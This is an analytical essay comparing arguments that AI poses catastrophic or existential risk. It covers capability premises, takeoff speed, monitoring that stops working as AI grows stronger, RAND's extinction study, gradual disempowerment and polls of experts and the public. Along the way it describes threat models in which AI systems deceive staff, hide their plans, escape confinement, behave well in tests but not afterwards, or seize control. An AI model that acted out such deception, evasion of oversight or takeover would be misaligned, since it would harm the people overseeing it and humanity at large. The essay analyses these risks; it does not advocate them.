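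Another reason to expect slower progress is that AI may run out of examples to learn from. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary on a 2026 debate about self-improvement, attributes to Patel the view that AI learns a skill only from many checkable examples. On this view, AI can combine skills in somewhat new ways, but progress stalls where the examples run out. If Patel is right, AI might stay for a long time near the level of the experts it learns from, especially in fields such as diplomacy or running a company.

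Greenblatt argued that AI research can drive rapid self-improvement, and the commentary is closer to his view. It questions whether developers had ready-made examples of everything current models can do. Patel's view would explain a long human-level stage without relying on slow institutions, but it is only as strong as the claim about learning it depends on.

### Uneven skills

There may never be a time when AI is about as good as people at everything, though the argument so far is written as if AI passes through such a stage. Real systems are much better at some tasks than others. MIRI expects weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong AIs to be well outside the human range.

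Imagine an AI that improves at four skills and takes two years to go from matching experts at each one to far exceeding them:

| Skill | Matches experts | Far exceeds experts |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Year 1 | Year 3 |
| Mathematics | Year 2 | Year 4 |
| Persuasion | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| Managing a long project | Year 6 | Year 8 |

From year 1 to year 8, at least one of the four skills is always in the human range, but the four are never all in it at once. When the AI matches experts at managing a long project, it has been far better than them at programming for three years. Someone who defines human-level AI as "at least as good as experts at everything" would say it arrives in year 6, when it is already superhuman in several ways, while someone who looks only at programming would say the human-level stage ended in year 3.

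The missing skills may also matter less than they seem. Go programs that could beat the best players had a weakness that much less skilled players could exploit. Before anyone found it, most people would have guessed that a program with such a basic gap in its understanding couldn't beat a champion. Similarly, an AI might do great harm, or greatly accelerate research, while still failing at things any competent adult can do.

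The order in which skills arrive therefore matters as much as the length of the human-level stage. The critics of "The Problem" hope to use human-level AIs for safety research, which would work best if AI became good at careful, hard-to-check reasoning before it became good at hacking and deception. If the order were reversed, three years of "human-level AI" could be dangerous and provide little help with safety research. The commentary on Patel's podcast gives some reason for concern about the order, since it predicts that AI doing AI research will by default concentrate on whatever is easy to measure.

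### Evidence about the pace

METR has the best-known measurements of how quickly AI's abilities are growing. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

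By May, METR's tests were no longer difficult enough. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that longer measurements were unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing vary with the period they cover. In the January data, it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months.

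The choice of doubling time greatly affects any projection. Going from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. That is 28 months if each doubling takes four months, and just over four years if each takes seven. Both projections go far beyond anything METR has measured. A model that succeeds half the time may also be far too unreliable to do a job alone.

A perfect forecast of the time horizon would help predict when AI can do long projects that people can also do, but it wouldn't be enough to predict how long human-level AI will last. The duration depends on what happens next, above all on how much AI research speeds up once AI does most of it.

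So far that acceleration appears limited. Anthropic, whose models led about a quarter of its AI research and development in August 2026, reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, since eliminating a quarter of the work would make research only 1.33 times faster. But the gains would grow quickly as AI took over the rest of the work, so a small acceleration now is weak evidence against a large one later.

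Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive differ by decades. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, a leading company is running copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with a record of accurate forecasting. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

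Some of the difference comes from what each group is predicting. *AI 2027* describes one possible course of events, while the institute's figures are medians. The institute's standard is also demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date when AI meets this standard would depend on its slowest-growing skill, so by then AI could have been superhuman at programming for years.

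An arrival date doesn't determine how long the human-level stage lasts, either. Someone could expect AGI in 2050 and superintelligence three months later, or AGI in 2028 and superintelligence twenty years later. A late arrival gives people more time to prepare with weak AI, but no extra time with human-level AI.

### Safeguards for each stage

In a fast takeoff, AIs could do a great deal of work even if the human-level stage were short. One critic of "The Problem" imagined a developer with well-aligned AIs that were slightly better than top human experts and could do 3 million years of work per year, with each copy running at 50 times human speed. If a fifth of that work went into safety, the AIs would do roughly as much safety work in two months as 10,000 people could do in eight years.

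This is a good reason not to judge the human-level stage only by how much calendar time it lasts, but it has two limits. Much of the extra work would have to be theoretical, because experiments wouldn't speed up nearly as much. More seriously, the example starts with AIs that are already well aligned, and the editor replied that this assumes much of what the critic needed to show. If the AIs were secretly misaligned, their years of safety research might make the next system more dangerous.

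*A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes William MacAskill's estimate of existential risk from AI as 1 to 10 percent, depending on the exact definition. He thinks of AI alignment as a series of steps. People try to align or control an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help with a human-level one, and then use both to help with something stronger. The number of steps matters because errors can accumulate. If each of five steps had a 95 percent chance of success given the earlier ones, all five would succeed about 77 percent of the time.

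A safeguard that works at one level of AI capability may fail at the next. Human reviewers can often catch a harmful change in code they understand, but not in code that is far beyond them. A developer that relies on human review should say how capable a system can become before review stops working, and have a replacement ready before anyone trains a system that capable. If progress is fast, review might be adequate for only a few weeks, so the developer has to prepare the replacement early.

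Dismissing a safeguard because a superintelligence could defeat it would also be a mistake. Shlegeris thinks that AIs much less capable than the superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book pose a substantial risk, and that people might hand control to them, willingly or not. Monitoring that catches such systems is worth having for that reason alone. While failures are still survivable, it could also provide evidence about how misalignment develops.

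Yudkowsky acknowledges that the technical dispute could affect policy. If a couple more years of testing were enough to make superintelligence safe, humanity might be able to get that time through measures less drastic than a worldwide shutdown. He wants the shutdown because he doesn't think those years would be enough.

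## How severe an outcome each premise supports

Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but other arguments about AI risk involve less severe outcomes. A terrorist's AI-designed virus might kill millions of people but leave the survivors in charge of the world, while a population of AIs might seize power and let people live. These outcomes don't all require the same abilities, so a capability premise that is strong enough for one may be too weak for another.

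### Four conclusions

The arguments lead to at least four different conclusions:

- A mass-casualty catastrophe kills millions of people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, and Sotala's threshold for a major strategic advantage is ten million.
- In a forcible takeover, AIs overpower humanity, as in Karnofsky's scenario. An AI with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage could do this alone.
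- In permanent disempowerment without a takeover, people gradually lose their influence over the future and can never get it back, although no AI ever attacks them.
- Extinction means that no humans are left alive.

We can't rank these outcomes by death toll alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while a disaster that killed an extraordinary number of people might leave survivors who could rebuild.

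A takeover is an existential catastrophe only if people can never regain control. Mass deaths are one only if they lead to a permanent loss, such as a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each of these steps needs its own argument. Severe disruption doesn't imply that civilisation will collapse, and a collapse doesn't imply extinction. A society that hasn't recovered after a century might still recover later.

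They express the overall risk as a sum:

P(existential outcome) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without *C*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI has a probability of 20 percent, and that humanity would have a 95 percent chance of avoiding every existential outcome if one happened. Such disasters then contribute 1 percentage point to the total probability of an existential outcome. Evidence that doubled the probability of a disaster to 40 percent would add only one more percentage point, unless it also showed that humanity was less likely to recover. Existential outcomes could also happen without such a disaster, for example through gradual disempowerment, and evidence about disasters might not affect their probability at all.

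### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, explains it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American.

Forecasters had often put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent. Vermeer's team doubted that such numbers were much use to policymakers, so they tried to work out how it could happen. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed, and then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. They set aside whether an AI would try to cause extinction and considered how it might do so using nuclear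 weapons, biological pathogens or climate change. They counted an attempt as successful only if it killed every human.

Like Thorstad, they concluded that nuclear war would most likely not cause extinction. They considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough, though deliberately heating the planet by other means might be. Overall, they found that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, but they couldn't rule extinction out.

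The main obstacle to establishing extinction is that some people could survive. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Such a pathogen would kill nearly 800 times as many people as Sotala's threshold requires, so an argument could establish a disaster far worse than any in history without establishing extinction.

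According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep operating without human support, because it would still have to deal with the survivors after society began to collapse.

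Vermeer describes all four as capabilities, although the first is a goal. He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The last requirement, continuing the work during the catastrophe, is hard to meet under weak capability premises. Terrorists with an AI that was good only at biology could supply the objective themselves and might keep their plan secret. But they would have no obvious way to continue their work through a pandemic that was killing nearly everyone, including the people who ran the power stations and perhaps the terrorists themselves. The premise that AI will have a few dangerous capabilities therefore supports a mass-casualty catastrophe much better than extinction.

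Skill at remote work would help Karnofsky's AIs persuade people and hide their plans, but they would also need machines to mine metals, repair power lines and make chips once the people who do these jobs were dead. His premise doesn't include such machines. A superintelligence could presumably design them, but building enough would take time, and until then it would have a reason to keep people alive.

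Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people care too much about its benefits to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. He supports safety research and measures that would help whatever the cause of the danger, such as better surveillance for pandemics. But his study doesn't settle whether a shutdown would be worthwhile, because it didn't assess how likely an AI was to take control and leave people alive, an outcome many supporters of a shutdown would also want to prevent.

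### Control as a route to extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory made this omission its main objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could later cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

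The Rotterdam figure shows that a conqueror can win without killing many people, but it is a poor guide to how many deaths an AI takeover would require. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands, and Dutch commanders could surrender on behalf of their troops, whereas nobody has the authority to surrender on behalf of the whole world. A country that can surrender may also fight on, as Britain did in 1940 and 1941 when bombing killed more than 40,000 of its civilians.

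Taking control should be easier than killing everyone. According to RAND, an AI would have to outlast humanity to kill everyone, which would leave it in control of whatever remained. But an AI could take control without being able to find and kill the last survivors.

One reader of the Observatory's article replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, and that bringing in loss of control unfairly changed the question. The Observatory's side answered that control makes extinction easier, because a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, and an AI permanently in control would have no need to hurry.

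The reader is right that RAND can't be faulted for not answering a question it didn't ask. But the Observatory's point matters even for RAND's narrower question, because an AI that already ruled the world would find most of the four requirements easier to meet. It would control the physical systems, have much less need to hide, and be able to make people build the machines that would eventually replace them.

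The AI would still need a reason to kill people, or at least to do something that killed them. In RAND's scenarios, the AI sets out to kill everyone. In MIRI's argument, a superintelligence might cause extinction as a side effect of using up land and energy that people need to live, but it would have to be powerful enough to transform much of the planet.

The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to the three methods in the study. Another reader thought critics should then name a different method. This repeats the dispute over Russell's chess analogy, and the answer again depends on how capable the AI is. An AI near human level would probably have to rely on technologies people already understand, so RAND's findings are useful evidence about what it could do. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might invent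 something RAND's experts couldn't have considered.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of the future without any AI trying to take it from them. They observe that economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests fairly well. They attribute this partly to people deliberately steering these systems, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, but more to the fact that the systems can't run without people.

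In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Companies therefore need people to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did nearly all this work, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

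People as a whole could lose influence without anyone planning it, even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked. If AI makes better and faster decisions than managers do, a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. If the economy grew twentyfold while people's share of income fell from 100 to 10 percent, they would have twice as much income as they do now. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet even basic needs. If competition from AI companies also made land and energy four times as expensive, people could afford only half as much of them as they can now.

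Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which AI gradually takes over tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, the early stages could look reassuring, because workers might be earning more than ever shortly before they lose most of their bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would only shift the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend for their income on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue, and they would have to trust it to keep paying.

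### Weak about goals, strong about capability

This argument assumes much less about AIs' goals than Karnofsky's or Carlsmith's does. It doesn't require AIs to conspire or seek power, so evidence that developers can prevent scheming would do little to refute it.

The capability premise of Kulveit and colleagues, though, is among the most demanding in the debate. They assume "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship, and they also discuss AI in police forces and armies. To be competitive, AI must be cheap as well as skilled, since a company has little reason to replace its lawyers with an equally good AI that costs ten times as much. Karnofsky's AIs, by comparison, need to do only what people can do on a computer.

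The word "gradual" can make the premise sound weaker than it is, because it describes how AI reaches these capabilities and not how capable AI must become. If progress stopped when AI could do half of all jobs, the people doing the other half would still have bargaining power. They might even gain more, because their work would be the bottleneck, as human review was in the studies of software companies.

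The premise doesn't require superintelligence, because AIs could replace most workers without being far better than the best humans at anything. Superintelligence doesn't guarantee the premise either, because governments might confine a superintelligence to a few laboratories and let most people keep their jobs. Neither premise implies the other, so gradual disempowerment isn't necessarily the more probable danger, even though it sounds less dramatic.

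*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, also says that disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. The paper quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. One of the paper's co-authors says in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that complete disempowerment and extinction, sudden or gradual, could be more likely than not.

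These are personal judgements. The argument that people's loss of influence would lead to extinction has a gap, because even a tiny share of a very large economy's output could feed everyone. For people to starve, they would have to lose almost all their property and public support, or the price of necessities would have to rise faster than their incomes. Either could happen if nobody with power had any reason to prevent it, but the loss of influence doesn't by itself show that either would.

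### Many smaller harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* also involves no takeover, but it ends in a collapse. She calls risks that build up through many smaller harms "accumulative" and those in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe "decisive". She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission does little damage but the total may do a great deal.

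Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has caused widespread unemployment. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling with their own crises fail to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

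Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected than any earlier civilisation, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that quickly became global.

This explains how a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic disrupted nearly every country, and most of them recovered. Close connections could make recovery harder if they spread the damage so widely that no undamaged region was left to help the others, but that requires further argument. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, about accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which her scenario supports better.

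Her general hypothesis has an unusually weak capability premise, since no single AI has to be superintelligent or even as versatile as a person. But her illustration also assumes that by 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI systems maintain and improve themselves, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Anyone relying on the weak premise would have to show that much less capable systems could also bring society to the point of collapse.

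### Whether people would resist

Jedlička's main objection to both accounts, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to notice what is happening, argue about what it means and organise against it.

The expectation of very advanced AI could change politics before anyone builds it. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He calls an abrupt social change of this kind a "social singularity".

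Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They think people might fail to coordinate, because the companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A country that limited AI might fall behind those that didn't. Eventually, security forces equipped with AI could stop protests before they had any effect. But Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that the outcome is inevitable, and they suggest interventions such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions.

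Jedlička slightly overstates his case against Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and for feedback that limits a crisis up to some threshold. But Jedlička is right that both arguments depend on resistance failing, and that competitive pressure alone doesn't show that it will.

The outcome of gradual disempowerment depends largely on when people resist. They have the most power while employers, governments and armies still need them, since they can strike or refuse orders. If wages are rising then, they may see little reason to use that power. But, as in Jedlička's bank run, people who expect to lose their jobs may act while their pay is still good.

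Resistance could also do harm. Jedlička thinks major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI. He argues that this widens the range of possible futures, but not that it makes them safer. Such a conflict might prevent gradual disempowerment but cause a mass-casualty catastrophe.

### Where each argument needs an extra step

In the table, "Yes" means that the capability the premise assumes is enough for the conclusion, if the argument's other assumptions about goals, opportunity and failed correction also hold. The other entries give the extra step the argument would need.

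| Capability premise | Mass-casualty catastrophe | Forcible takeover | Permanent disempowerment without a takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Yes | Yes | People let it replace them in most roles | It can keep itself running without people |
| Expert-level AIs in very large numbers | Yes | Most of the AIs coordinate | They can also do most physical work | They coordinate and can keep themselves running without people |
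| A few dangerous capabilities | Yes | The attacker can hold on to power | AI becomes able to replace people in most roles | The attacker can reach every group of survivors |
| AI that can replace people in almost all roles | Conflict or neglect kills millions | The AIs seek power together | Yes | People lose access to what they need to live |
| Many limited AI systems that each do some harm | The harms reinforce one another | Some AIs become able to seize power | AI becomes able to replace people in most roles | The collapse leaves no lasting group of survivors |

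## What readers are asked to accept, and what they do accept

A reader also has to believe the extra steps in that table. An argument can fail to persuade because its first premise sounds absurd, or because the story leading from a believable premise to a catastrophe is long and doubtful. Authors disagree about which is the greater obstacle, and surveys help only to a limited extent because they seldom separate the capability premise from everything else.

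### The cost of each premise

A reader who accepts superintelligence has to believe in abilities that nobody has seen. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay that takes AI risk seriously, complains that authors often rely on three of them to explain how an AI wins: building advanced nanotechnology, improving itself recursively, and persuading anyone of anything. In one of its examples, taken from Yudkowsky, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes somebody to mix the proteins. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike at a set time. Yudkowsky offers this as the simplest thing a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do, but Nintil thinks it will sound preposterous to many people.

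A defender can drop the nanotechnology and say only that a superintelligence would find some way to win, as in Russell's comparison with chess. But that gives the reader no specific plan to evaluate. Nintil answers that we roughly know the laws of physics, so we can foresee the outline of an AI's plan, if not the specifics. It would probably hack, bribe and impersonate people, and eventually build robots. Nintil makes an exception for software, where surprises are common. The Pegasus spyware, for example, took over phones by building a working computer inside the code that reads an old image format.

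The argument from numbers assumes a more familiar kind of skill, but readers must also believe that most of the copies would take the same side and that nobody would switch them off in time. The Hugging Face breach makes this easier to imagine, but readers may still doubt that something similar could happen on a far larger scale.

Readers most easily believe that AI has a few dangerous capabilities, because they can watch a model do something like break into a browser. The author then has the difficult task of explaining how that ability leads to a catastrophe.

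### Burdensome details

Each detail in a scenario is another thing that could be false. Suppose an AI's plan requires it to steal money, pay a laboratory to make a virus, deceive the laboratory's staff, release the virus and prevent an effective response. If each of these five steps has a 70 percent chance of success if the earlier ones succeed, the plan has about a 17 percent chance. A vivid story can make readers think the plan is more likely to succeed than that, because they can picture it more easily.

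Sotala agrees with critics that the standard story has many "burdensome details". In that story, a research group builds an AI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He therefore offers alternatives at each step. The AI might not have to escape, because its owners might release it to make money, to commit a crime, on ethical grounds, because they trusted it, or because they were dying and had little to lose. It might also stay confined as an adviser whose advice had never been wrong, so that nobody dared to ignore it. These alternatives make that step more probable, but they also give the reader more scenarios to judge.

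A doubtful detail weakens an argument only if the conclusion depends on it. If nanotechnology proved impossible, a superintelligence might use a virus instead, so refuting Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example wouldn't refute his argument. Authors could prevent some fruitless disputes by saying which details their conclusions depend on and which are only illustrations.

Nintil's own argument leaves out the disputed abilities to see whether any danger remains. The essay assumes no nanotechnology beyond what biology already does, an AI that can improve itself only slightly, and manipulation no better than that of the most skilled con artist. The AI still remembers everything it reads, plans better than people and thinks roughly 100 times faster. Nintil compares it to a version of Google whose employees have these advantages and communicate by telepathy, and thinks such an entity could threaten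 humanity's existence given enough time.

This premise is stronger than it sounds. Nintil defines the AI as having a vastly more accurate model of the world than any human in the areas that matter for competing over resources. Nobody has seen that ability either, and it could fill much of the role that nanotechnology had in Yudkowsky's scenario. The essay also assumes that the AI's goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable, so why an AI would have that goal needs a separate argument.

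### Modest premises and weak remedies

A premise can also be too easy to accept. Suppose an author who expects superintelligence to kill everyone says only that AI will help criminals write convincing emails. Most readers will agree and suggest better email filters, which is a sensible response to that danger but not to the one the author expects.

Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, recommends starting with modest dangers anyway. He studies attacks on AI models, and wrote the essay between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He ranks dangers by how capable AI would have to be to cause them. Mass phishing needs models not much better than those of early 2025, mass unemployment needs considerably better ones, and extinction needs AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Since he thinks extinction is less likely than the other harms and would come after them, he would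 first persuade people of the dangers they find plausible. Governments could then extend their rules for those dangers to the worse ones.

Carlini's own change of mind shows a weakness of this approach. In 2019 he went to a dinner about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but he now thinks the people worried about its successors were right. Someone who worries only about what current models can do might make the same mistake and relax each time a new model causes no disaster.

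Carlini admits that his plan fails if AI goes from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, because nobody would have time to learn from the earlier harms. It could also fail under slow progress if people got used to those harms. Some remedies for the earlier harms may also be no help against later ones. For example, an email filter can block a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, but it does nothing about an AI that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

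### The argument from human frailty

Some critics think the modest dangers make concern about superintelligence unnecessary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs their reasoning from comments in the media and calls it the argument from human frailty. "Frailty" includes ignorance, bias, selfishness and carelessness among the people who design, use or regulate AI. In outline, the argument is:

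1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. We can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. We have good reasons to do this even if we ignore existential risk.
4. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about AGI, superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The third step is hard to dispute, since careful design and regulation are worth having anyway. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because people could work on both problems, and they may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which frailties matter most.

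The first step has a different problem. Suppose several research groups each publish a harmless result, and the results are dangerous only when combined. If nobody acted badly, the danger didn't require frailty. A defender could reply that the groups' failure to coordinate was a frailty, but by that standard every technological disaster involves frailty, and we learn almost nothing from the premise. Building a superintelligence that nobody can control would also count as a frailty, and people would have to study superintelligence to avoid building one.

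The review adds that people may be unable to overcome their limitations well enough, and that with superintelligence they may get only one chance.

The argument also depends on the assumption that remedies for present AI would work on much stronger systems. If they worked only on AI up to expert level, most of the risk in the invented example from the first section would remain. Careless people make today's AI dangerous, which is a good reason to reduce carelessness, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would be safe if careful people used it.

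### Arguing from less than one believes

An author who expects superintelligence may still argue from a weaker premise. Nintil thinks that an argument should use only the premises its conclusion requires, and that authors can add stronger ones later to argue for further risk. Nintil concedes that the weaker premises cover less of the danger.

This isn't dishonest in itself, because the author also believes the weaker premise. But an author who expects superintelligence doesn't believe that AI will stop at expert level. They can only assume it for the sake of argument, as Nintil does with its limits on technology, and they need to tell readers they are doing so.

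A weak premise is misleading when the author's recommendations depend on a stronger one. If someone argues that AI will help hackers and then calls for a worldwide halt to AI development, readers can't assess the real reason for the halt. The critics who compared MIRI's essay to a warning about an invasion on the wrong coast had a similar concern.

Authors can avoid this by stating both beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, did so in September 2026. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he said the risk from present models is low, but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Clearly, he is worried about systems that don't exist yet, and rules designed only for present models wouldn't satisfy him.

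### What AI experts accept

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with AI experience, about 10 percent of those invited. Two-thirds were academics, and about ten were safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is a strong assumption.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
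|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

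Many of these experts doubted the capability premise itself, or at least that it would come true soon. The one-third who thought people could always turn AIs off rejected a later step, on which Karnofsky's argument depends heavily. Field collected the answers before the models of 2026 existed, so opinions about how far away AGI is may have changed.

Only 21 percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 percent had at most heard of it. Field also asked about scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew that idea, 15 percent thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

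Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so concern could also lead to familiarity. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in a fellowship on the subject.

Field then randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: an excerpt from Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning by Bill Joy about technology in general, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. None of them changed people's views significantly. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The readings also differed in author, tone and subject, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown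 which capability premise was more persuasive.

### How readers rated eleven arguments

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, summarised the main arguments and objections to them. They also tested the arguments on the American public in a poll that AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls "small and scrappy". About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated again. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

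In the largest round, 65 percent of people gave the same estimate after reading, 20 percent gave a higher one and 15 percent a lower one. The arguments that raised estimates most were these:

- People whom AI makes much more powerful might choose futures that others would consider catastrophic.
- AI could speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them.
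- Events could start to move too fast for people to influence them.

Arguments about AI as a superior second species, or as a highly competent agent with bad goals, raised estimates less. An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective. One reader of the results suggested that this argument may have pulled people's estimates down towards the 5 percent chance of extinction it cited.

These results do not show that weaker capability premises persuade more people. An AI that helps people develop weapons could be much less capable than one that dominates humanity as a new species, but the arguments also differ in whether people or AIs have the harmful goals. And AI that lets a few people choose everyone's future would have to be very powerful. The ranking is also unreliable, with about 45 people per argument. Participants rated the control about music the third most compelling argument, although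 it was among the worst at raising their estimates.

The objections had a clearer effect. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. An author who presents the other side fairly may therefore persuade fewer readers, at least if the objections go unanswered.

### Polls about superintelligence

The closest comparison of two capability premises comes from a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes expert-level AI as performing as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI as significantly exceeding the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The breakdown below for expert-level AI comes from Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level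 and Superhuman AI* (2025), and the breakdown for superhuman AI comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Nobody should develop it until it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Total | 57% | 64% |

The stronger premise, that AI would be superhuman rather than expert-level, nearly doubled support for never developing the technology but raised the total by only seven points. Respondents found reasons that applied to both kinds of AI about equally persuasive for each. For example, 60 percent thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 59 percent said the same of superhuman AI. Among the quarter of respondents who knew most about what AI can already do, the totals were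 almost identical, at 71 and 72 percent.

Even the seven-point difference may not be entirely due to capability. According to the descriptions people read, critics warn of "significant risks" from expert-level AI but "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. Everyone answered questions about both, so the contrast may have affected their answers. The Future of Life Institute also has a stake in the subject, since it released the poll with a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

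The poll casts doubt on the idea that the public finds superintelligence too strange to believe in. About half of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, although they had just read that companies intended to build it. In Field's survey, 42 percent of experts thought AGI was too far away to worry about. The two surveys asked different questions, but specialists may be less willing than the public to accept a strong premise.

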